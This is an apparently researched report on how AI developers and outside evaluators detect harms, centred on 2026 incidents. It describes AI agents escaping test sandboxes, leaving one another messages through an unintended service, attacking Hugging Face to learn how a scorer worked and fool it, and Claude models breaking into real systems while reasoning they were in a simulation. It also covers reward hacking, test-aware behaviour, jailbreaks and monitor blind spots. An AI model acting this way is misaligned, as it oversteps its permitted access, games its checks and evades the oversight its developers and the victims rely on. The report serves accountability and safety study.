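Cybersecurity tests measure how well a model can break into computer systems. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests and run them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that are supposed to have little or no connection to the outside world. During such tests at OpenAI, agents got out of their sandboxes, exchanged messages through an internal service not intended for this purpose, and broke into Hugging Face.

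| Date in 2026 | Event | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet | An OpenAI team observes both in late May |
| 27 June | Agents probe OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI staff, who let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity brings down an internal service | OpenAI's security staff, who repair the service; tests resume on 7 July |
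| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announces an attack by an unknown AI model on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents gain control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI, which then connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | The public |

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, but its information was scattered among people who did not put it together. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the signs in late May should have led to an earlier response. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June worked out that agents were using an improvised message board but decided that the test did not have to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. The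 leaders who handled the failure in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

OpenAI had records of what its agents did but didn't know they had broken into Hugging Face, which noticed the attack first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems started a separate investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Hugging Face hadn't known whose model the intruder was, so the two companies needed each other's evidence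 to establish that they were investigating the same attack.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That is a fair description of the alert on 19 July, but Hugging Face had already published its own account of the attack. The announcement also said the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they instead found the agents already had a way to produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers as legitimate. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents'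 reasoning, but asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the missed warnings in May and June.

The agents had written much of this down as they worked. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding, but it did not run them on these tests. In October 2026, METR reported finding gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

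OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

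Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner had noticed any of these incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. The two victims Anthropic had reached by 30 July, when it told the public, hadn't noticed either. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that a large security effort that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

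Even the July search missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The result is strong evidence that Anthropic did not overlook many similar cases, although the search relied on automated checks.

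Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' values, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September, Anthropic reported experiments in which it restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did little to change the model's behaviour, and only unambiguous evidence made it stop. The company concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that it had acted recklessly. It regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, because none had combined mixed evidence about whether the setting was real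 with a task that had no permitted solution.

Other organisations reported similar events. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. According to Axios, Meta also acknowledged that its models had hacked real systems during testing. The public learned about most of these cases from the organisations that ran the tests. If a victim doesn't notice an intrusion and the tester doesn't look for one, nobody else is likely to find out.

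### What companies choose to study

Commercial pressure can influence which risks a developer studies at all. A company has good reason to measure whether customers like its product and keep using it, but less reason to find out whether some become dependent on it, and a written finding that they do could help someone who sues. Strauss and colleagues argue that the companies with the most data about deployed AI therefore have the weakest incentive to study its harms publicly.

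To see what companies do publish, they collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research, with help from an OpenAI model. They then searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 for words associated with high-risk uses and problems. They divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half an OpenAI paper. This gave 3,578 university papers and 1,527 company papers.

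About 6% of the university papers and 4% of the company papers matched at least one of the high-risk topics. The difference is small overall but varies a lot by topic. The last two columns below show the study's counts divided by each group's total output.

| Topic | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
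| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 28 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| Effects on behaviour | 16 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Disclosure and audits | 15 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their output, companies published much less than universities on medicine and misinformation, and about twice as much on accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors. Commercial incentives could explain this pattern, since paying customers notice those errors. Neither group published much on effects on behaviour, a topic that includes sycophancy, persuasion and addiction. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction or with users forming relationships with chatbots. The data end in March 2025, a month before OpenAI released its sycophantic update.

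The counts are rough. A search for words such as "hospital" and "clinician" misses papers that use other terms and catches papers unrelated to safety. Only 26% of the medical papers were classed as safety research. Strauss and colleagues did not collect papers from Meta's website, and 92 abstracts were missing. They also give the number of university papers on medicine as 57 in one place and 53 in another.

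A more serious limitation is that the study counts publications, which are only part of what companies know. It excludes system cards, in which developers describe their safety tests of a new model. It also can't count internal research such as OpenAI's work on emotional reliance, which existed in April 2025 but had no role in the decision to release the update. Companies have published more on these topics since then, including OpenAI's estimates of mental distress among ChatGPT users and the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues.

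The counts also can't show why companies chose their topics. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harm. A researcher who believes that AI could escape human control may neglect medical errors without any commercial pressure. After the incidents of 2026, that researcher's priorities also look less speculative than they did when the study appeared.

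Companies can also influence what others publish about them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who sees only the developer's report can find weak arguments in it but not incidents it omits, which is one reason to give evaluators direct access. Developers also choose what to disclose in their own reports. Forlini notes that OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack omitted the instructions researchers had given the agents.

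However, developers' incentives don't always favour silence. Anthropic published incidents that the victims it contacted hadn't noticed, and OpenAI withdrew an update that its test users had liked. Both companies had a reputation to protect, and Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, when admitting such a failure was probably less damaging than it would have been in June.

### The developers' reply

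Developers respond that their blind spots will shrink as monitoring improves, and they have some evidence. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, uses tools in a test or reinforcement learning run. Anthropic tested its new safeguards on its three main incidents and found that monitors able to block an action as it happens reliably catch this kind of behaviour.

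These are favourable tests, because the companies knew what they were looking for. OpenAI says it used what it learned from the investigation to improve the monitor it used to review past runs. That is a reasonable way to prevent a repeat, but catching a known attack is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch an unfamiliar one. Anthropic also found that some of its new monitors, which read transcripts after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the actions as causing no real harm.

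Better monitoring also fills only some of the gaps. It can help a developer read logs it already holds, but it doesn't provide logs from downloaded models or show what happened to a user after a conversation. These monitors look for dangerous actions and may not flag a chatbot that pleases its users too much.

People still have to act on the alerts. OpenAI's monitoring tool worked on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If most alerts turn out to be false, staff will be under pressure to decide quickly that the next one is false too.

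## What do outsiders find that developers do not?

Outsiders can try methods that a developer's staff haven't used, and some of them know the people a model has harmed, though they can't search the developer's logs. For example, a government laboratory may understand how foreign hackers work. A parent may be the only person to notice that a child has stopped seeing friends.

### Specialists who test models

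Government AI institutes may know things about threats that companies do not. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside testing may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified fields, where developers may not have the necessary data or expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a recent example, in which experts at the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards that works for many requests. The jailbreak produced forbidden answers across the malicious hacking requests that OpenAI had supplied for the test.

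The institute has also shown how much a result depends on the tester's effort. It had models attack simulated computer networks and raised the limit on the text they could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. A tester who stopped at 10 million tokens would have underestimated what a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

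Independent evaluators develop tests that they can repeat on many companies' models. METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a person would take to do the longest tasks the model can probably complete. METR's first estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had succeeded in some runs by reward hacking. Without those runs, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

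Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when given reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or train some of its knowledge out of it. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but in 52% of these runs its written reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, compared with none of the comparison runs. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so the correct answers are less reassuring. Apollo could detect the model's suspicion only because OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning.

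Subject experts may know little about AI, but they can judge whether a test measures the right thing. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test about dangerous viruses, which might measure the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. Experts can also show that a question has no agreed answer. For example, OpenAI could not have learned from an automated score how often clinicians disagree about ChatGPT's mental-health answers.

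Academics can spend months comparing many companies and usually don't need a developer's permission to publish. For example, Annamalai and colleagues attacked a copy of Anthropic's usage-analysis system.

### People who see the harm

Journalists, users and affected people often learn about harms that no test was designed to detect. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,331 public reports of incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. The reports came from sources such as press investigations, lawsuits and regulators' announcements. The researchers labelled each incident with the failure most directly involved.

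| Main failure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed, governed or relied on the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | 297 | 22% |
| The model's technical behaviour | 196 | 15% |
| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

In many of these incidents, the harmed child had never used the system. At a school in Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, students used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates from ordinary photographs. The girls had no account with the app's maker and no conversation to rate, so a company that relied on customer complaints would not have learned of the harm.

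Other harms depend on what an institution does with a model's answer. In 2025, an AI weapons detector at a high school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues consider the error itself ordinary. It became serious because the school's procedure did not require a person to confirm the alarm before armed police responded. The detector's maker could have measured its false alarm rate precisely without learning how the police would respond to a false alarm. This was a specialised system, but the same problem would arise if a school connected a general-purpose model to its alarms.

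Families can also notice changes that take months. Jiao and colleagues discuss a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after a long relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. They point out that no single message in such a relationship has to break a safety rule, so a system that checks messages one at a time may find nothing wrong.

The figures in the table are provisional, because the coders agreed only moderately about the causes of failure. They disagreed most often about similar categories, such as breaking a social norm and breaking a regulation, which both belong to the largest group, so the broad totals are probably more reliable than the finer ones. Giving each incident a single cause is a bigger problem. Snap's My AI discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and Jiao and colleagues attribute this failure to its deployment. A more careful model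 might have declined, so the table probably understates how often better models would help.

### What incident databases record

Most of Jiao and colleagues' cases came from incident databases, which collect reports of harm from many companies' systems. The two best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that contributors send news articles and other documents to the AI Incident Database, where human editors check them. The database contained 1,460 incidents at the time of the study. Just 123 named people had sent in 84% of the submissions, so the contents depend heavily on what a small group reads.

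The OECD's monitor uses language models to sort news articles. It contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Articles about the same event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries, so the total includes some duplicates.

Mengesha and colleagues describe six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone must detect the harm, recognise that AI was at fault, record it, and report it. The database must then pick up the report and accept it as relevant. Suppose a dramatic harm has a 90% chance of passing each step and a slow, diffuse harm has a 50% chance. About 53% of the dramatic harms would reach the database, but only 1.6% of the slow ones. If both kinds were equally common, the database would contain 34 dramatic harms for every slow one. The case of the pensioner with the forged bank letter would probably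 drop out at the second step, because she cannot tell that AI wrote the letter.

Fame also affects how many incidents are linked to a company. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. That may reflect ChatGPT's large number of users and OpenAI's coverage in English-language media as much as any difference in safety. Technical failures that kill nobody are less likely to make the news, so *Scheming in the wild* (2026) proposes searching other public information for cases of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its users or developers did not give it.

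A rise in reported incidents is also hard to interpret. AI may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or more journalists may be writing about it. If reports triple while use quadruples, and people report the same share of harms as before, the harm per use has fallen by a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues want analysts to estimate harm and use separately, and to give no answer when the evidence is too weak.

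They tried this on conversations in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025, and estimated that the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the twelve concerned individuals and three concerned safety tests, so most of the estimate probably comes from the other three, which describe a general pattern. One of these three relies on a statement by OpenAI about its own users. The database could show that the problem existed, but the estimate of its scale apparently depended on a figure only the developer could produce.

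Incident databases are better at showing that something went wrong than at explaining why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that they contain mostly high-level information, and that outsiders can't analyse the more detailed records developers keep private.

### Who publishes evidence on social impacts?

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of what developers and outsiders publish. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources. Third parties alone produced 211 of the later sources, and developers alone produced 17. In the other 20, developers tested both their own models and those of others.

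Coders scored each report on seven topics. A report got 0 if it gave no evaluation of the topic, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation and put it in context. The table below shows how many release reports scored above zero on each topic, and how many third-party results the researchers found. Many third-party sources test more than one model, so one source can provide several results.

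| Topic | Release reports covering it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 465 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Financial cost | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Privacy and data protection | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Environmental cost | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 15 (8%) | 0 |

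Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a developer's report scores zero for every topic it leaves out, while a third party's work is scored only on the topics it covers. Based on the published figures, the release reports averaged about 0.56 over all seven topics, but about 1.7 on the topics they covered. The 0.77 average seems to include developers' later reports as well. Developers therefore explained their evaluations less fully than outsiders, but much of the gap comes from topics they did not mention.

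Outsiders did the most work on topics they could study by questioning a model and reading its answers. They published nothing on the people who label training data and review disturbing content, because that would require knowing how many workers the developer employed, where, and for what tasks. Their estimates of financial cost typically scored only 1. Neither Anthropic nor outsiders had published anything on the environmental impact of Anthropic's models. Outsiders also concentrated on popular models, most of them American, followed by Chinese ones.

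Developers' reporting on bias and environmental cost has declined. Meta, for example, evaluated bias in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for model developers. One said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies had stopped reporting environmental costs because they did not want to look bad. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the motives are consistent with the decline in environmental reporting, since the companies had already shown that they could report these costs.

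The comparison covers only published evaluations, so a developer that tested a model for bias but kept the results private would score zero. Reuel and colleagues scored how fully the reports described the evaluations, not how good the evaluations were. They also left out joint evaluations with the UK institute, METR and Apollo, which covered subjects outside the seven topics, such as biosecurity. Their results therefore provide little evidence about who does better work on catastrophic risks.

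### How a flaw report travels

An outsider who finds a problem still has to tell someone who can fix it. The problem might be wording that gets chatbots from five companies to write scam letters they would normally refuse to write. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting such flaws, consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and found obstacles at every stage.

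Outside researchers first have to find out where to report a problem. Many of the AI researchers interviewed did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and a developer may have two or three channels for different kinds of problem. Google's vulnerability programme, for example, accepts reports on three of the company's four categories of prompt-based attack and sends reports of harmful content elsewhere. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports.

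The person reporting a flaw then fills in a form, which has seven fields in one of OpenAI's systems and 53 in the longest one. A short form encourages people to report, but it may not give the developer enough information to reproduce the flaw. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model's version, the product it was running in, and the user's location. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box. Once the report arrives, the developer's staff try to reproduce the flaw, judge how urgent it is and decide whether to fix it.

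The other four companies may know nothing about it. The Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share information, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share outsiders' reports with competitors. The researcher must therefore fill in five forms or leave some of the chatbots exposed. Software security has long had coordinating bodies, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, that pass a report to every affected company, but few AI researchers seem to know about them.

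FLARE-AI is an open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. It starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form does not accept the report and directs the researcher to the proper authorities, because possessing or sending such evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the form requires as few as six answers and produces a machine-readable report, which the researcher can download or send to their choice of developers, security agencies and incident databases. Its designers defined flaws broadly, as in the earlier paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), so the form accepts reports of harms to users as well as security weaknesses.

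Several recipients of reports, including some developers, helped design FLARE-AI, and several have committed to integrating it with their own systems. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Easier reporting could also send each company more duplicate and mistaken reports, which would take staff more time to sort. FLARE-AI does not prepare reports for regulators, so it can't replace the incident reports that some laws require.

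### Limits on outside testing

Many outside evaluators have only black-box access, which means they can send requests to a model and read its answers but can't examine its internal calculations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains that when testers must use the public version, its safeguards can also hide what the model could do without them, and request limits can leave testers with too little data.

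Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests. A tester who can send only 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. If the public then sends a billion similar requests, the model will give about 100,000 dangerous answers.

Outside evaluators often have little time as well. Apollo and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that access also depends on the developer's goodwill. Most third-party evaluations have not included access to a developer's live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), so outsiders had little chance of finding the weaknesses that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face.

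Researchers who test a model without an invitation can face legal threats or lose their accounts. Ziosi and colleagues describe proposals for a safe harbour, a promise that developers won't punish people who test their models in good faith. The EU's Code of Practice gives some evaluators legal protection, but a user who investigates a chatbot independently may not qualify.

Invited evaluators face a different problem, because the developer may control the evaluation. Ziosi and colleagues cite studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what to examine, and could sometimes prevent publication of a bad result. Such arrangements can favour quick numerical tests over slower studies of how people are affected. Even when the UK institute got past GPT-5.5's safeguards, it used malicious requests supplied by OpenAI, so the test couldn't show whether OpenAI's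 list left out an important kind of misuse.

Few organisations have the expertise and computing power for demanding evaluations. METR measured GPT-5.4's time horizon, helped investigate OpenAI's escaped agents, reviewed Anthropic's risk report and took part in Anthropic's pilot on usage data. Its experience with several companies is valuable, but if its staff tend to overlook a kind of risk, the outside reviews of those companies may all miss it.

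### Confirmation or discovery

Developers tend to describe outside tests as support for their own. The Frontier Model Forum describes three functions for third parties. They can confirm a developer's assessment by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or checking whether its conclusions follow from the evidence. They can make the assessment more robust by trying different methods, and they can supplement the developer's staff or expertise. The forum says these assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. OpenAI similarly describes third-party evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. It wants every report to state which claim the test was designed to examine.

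This approach makes sense because internal teams know their systems well, outside evaluators vary in skill, and a test with a clearly stated claim is easier to check. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 would have been about twice as high if nobody had asked whether the model's successes were genuine.

A developer can't make a claim about a risk it hasn't thought of, and an evaluator who only checks the developer's claims probably won't find that risk either. Finding such risks is a separate job from checking claims, and outsiders need to choose their own questions to do it. Longpre and colleagues argue that developers can't identify every critical flaw in their systems, particularly when people use them in ways the developers never considered. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that independent methods "can surface risks invisible to internal evaluation frameworks". However, its report describes assessors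 whom the developer engages, at a time and depth that the developer chooses, whereas journalists and harmed families act without being engaged.

The industry's account is most convincing for the severe risks that the forum's report addresses. For example, an outsider can't safely measure how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon without the developer's cooperation. The account is less convincing for the harms that Jiao and colleagues studied, most of which depended on what schools, companies and other people did with a system after its release. In one case, a student was handcuffed, and no developer had to make a claim about the school's alarm procedure beforehand.

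## Do developers act on what outsiders tell them?

An outside finding makes a model safer only if someone who controls the model acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), by Stephen Casper and three colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, tries to measure how often that happens. The researchers looked for public evidence that developers had responded to evaluators' findings, and for most of the serious ones they found no response that met their standard.

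### Counting the responses

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers kept the adverse findings that rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described a possible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. They then applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance.

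| Group | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 | |
| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| Significant, with an adequate company response on public record | 25 | 14% of significant findings |
| Significant, with no such response | 154 | 86% of significant findings |
| Adverse, with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of adverse findings |
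| Adverse, with binding action | 1 | Less than 1% of adverse findings |

Developers can't easily dismiss these findings as irrelevant, because their own frameworks define the hazards. But the frameworks mostly cover severe risks, so we can't infer much from the 86% figure about how developers respond to evidence of bias or harm to children.

A response counted only if it was a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly.

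Suppose a university team finds wording that gets a chatbot to write working ransomware. The finding counts as answered if the developer announces that it has retrained a filter because of the team's report, and the filter now blocks that wording. Thanking the team and promising to keep improving safety doesn't count, because a promise is not a specific mitigation. Retraining the filter without telling anyone doesn't count either, although the chatbot is then just as safe.

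A public answer can leave doubt about whether the fix works. The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI claims to have addressed a problem with the model's safeguards. OpenAI also says that its external red-teaming campaigns, in which outsiders attack a model to find weaknesses, confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration. A fix like this could count as an answer under the Belfer study's definition if the company credited the evaluator, so evaluators may not have checked a fix for each of the 25 answered findings.

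### What a missing response can hide

The Belfer Center researchers found limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outside findings in ways that others can attribute and verify. This does not show that developers ignored 154 serious warnings.

A developer may have good reasons not to publicise a fix. Describing a new filter can help attackers get around it, and a fix may go unannounced among hundreds of changes in the next model. Sometimes a fix isn't possible, because a developer that has published a model's weights can't change the copies other people have downloaded. Developers also had about three months at most to answer a finding published in August 2026 before the study appeared in November.

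The developer may also think the finding is wrong or out of date. OpenAI points out that many earlier evaluations tested models as chatbots, by prompting them with questions as a user would. Those results may not apply to a model that now works as an agent. A developer that rejects a finding for a good reason isn't negligent if it doesn't add a mitigation, but the public can't judge the reason unless the developer publishes it.

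The system cards that developers publish with new models include little outside work. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal, which leaves an average of about two outside evaluations per card. Some of the outside evaluators also received funding from developers they helped to evaluate.

Contracts can keep both the finding and the response private. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that an exit clause may encourage a developer to take part in a review but also lets it stop adverse findings from reaching the public. Readers then learn only that a review took place. Even without such a clause, the public may learn of a finding late. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discusses for the first time some findings from a separate collaboration that an Anthropic employee started. The participating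 companies had no right to approve the report, and METR calls this lack of approval rights a meaningful improvement.

A developer's staff may also downgrade a finding before anyone decides whether to act on it. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reports that Google DeepMind's outside testers choose their own methods, but the company's experts then review the model's outputs, rate the severity of any harm and write the internal reports.

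The Belfer figure of 14% is the share of serious findings that developers act on, multiplied by the share of those actions that they publicly document and credit to outsiders. Neither share is known. If developers publicly credit outsiders for half of these fixes, they act on about 28% of serious findings, but if they do so for only a fifth, they act on about 70%. Public records alone can't establish which is closer to the truth. Very low rates of disclosure are harder to believe because a developer has something to gain from saying it fixed a serious flaw, though security and legal worries also give it reasons not to.

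No frontier developer appears to have replied publicly to the study by early December 2026, less than three weeks after its release. A year earlier, OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help protect against blind spots. This explains why OpenAI invites outsiders to test its models, but not how often their findings lead it to change a model.

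### How to tell silence from inaction

The easiest way to find out whether developers act on outside findings is to ask them. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's largest companies disclose about AI risks, did not directly assess internal practice. Its researchers therefore contacted the 178 companies for which they had contact details, so that each could correct the record. The study selected companies by market value, which left out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If researchers sent each developer its list of unanswered findings, a developer that had fixed a flaw could easily say so. Continued silence would then be stronger evidence of inaction than the lack of a public announcement, though a developer could also claim a fix it never made.

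Retesting can check such a claim. If the original attack still works on the current model, the developer has not fixed the flaw, whatever it did internally. If the attack fails, the report may not be the reason, because newer models often resist old attacks anyway. Evaluators could estimate the effect of reporting by staggering their reports. Suppose they have 20 similar jailbreaks, report ten chosen at random, and wait three months before reporting the rest. If the developer has blocked nine of the reported jailbreaks and four of the others by then, reporting probably accounts for about five of the nine fixes. This method suits only minor flaws, because it delays reporting ten of them by three months.

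Neither method shows why a developer did not fix a reported problem. That requires internal records of when the report arrived, who assessed it, what they decided and what changed. These records would show whether a repair failed, the developer decided to accept the risk, or nobody read the report. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Casper also helped to write, argues for audits with access to this kind of non-public information.

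*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that developers document their corrective actions and justifications, then submit them to the verifier and to the body that oversees verifiers. The verifier would retest the system to see whether the corrections work in real use and whether they have caused related problems. The public would not need to see every detail of a fix, because a party other than the developer would have checked it.

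The Belfer Center researchers reach a similar recommendation by comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies respond more consistently. Some laws and codes already create such duties (covered in a later section).

### What guidance wants from participation

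People affected by AI systems seldom write evaluation reports, so we can't tell from the Belfer count whether developers listen to them. Many public bodies and campaign groups want companies to consult these people while a system is still in development. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) analysed 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD, the United Nations and Amnesty International. They left out guidance from private companies so they could compare what non-commercial bodies hope for with commercial practice.

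To learn about that practice, they surveyed 130 people who work on AI, asking most questions about one specific system, and interviewed ten of them. They then estimated how much current practice contributes to each benefit the guidance is meant to bring.

| Hoped-for benefit | Organisations that mention it | Estimated contribution of current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing power over decisions | 26 | Very low |
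| Understanding the setting in which people will use the system | 26 | Medium, with limited scope |
| Anticipating risks | 22 | Medium, with limited scope |
| Public understanding and trust | 16 | Very low |
| Public scrutiny and monitoring | 15 | Low, with limited scope |

Companies mainly consult people who matter to their revenue or legal position, which limits the scope of consultation. Among the survey's respondents, 58% said their team involved stakeholders to understand what those stakeholders needed, and 41% said it was to fit customers' expectations better. Only 11% said it was to give affected people a say. Legal requirements were a reason for 28%, and those who chose this reason ranked it second in importance on average.

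The survey shows a wide gap between the people a system affects and the people its makers consult. About 32% of respondents said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% involved such people. For the general public, the figures were 28% and 4%. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it, and found no significant difference. Only about five of the 130 respondents involved the public, so the test for that group could easily have missed a modest difference. Even so, the gap between the percentages is hard to dismiss.

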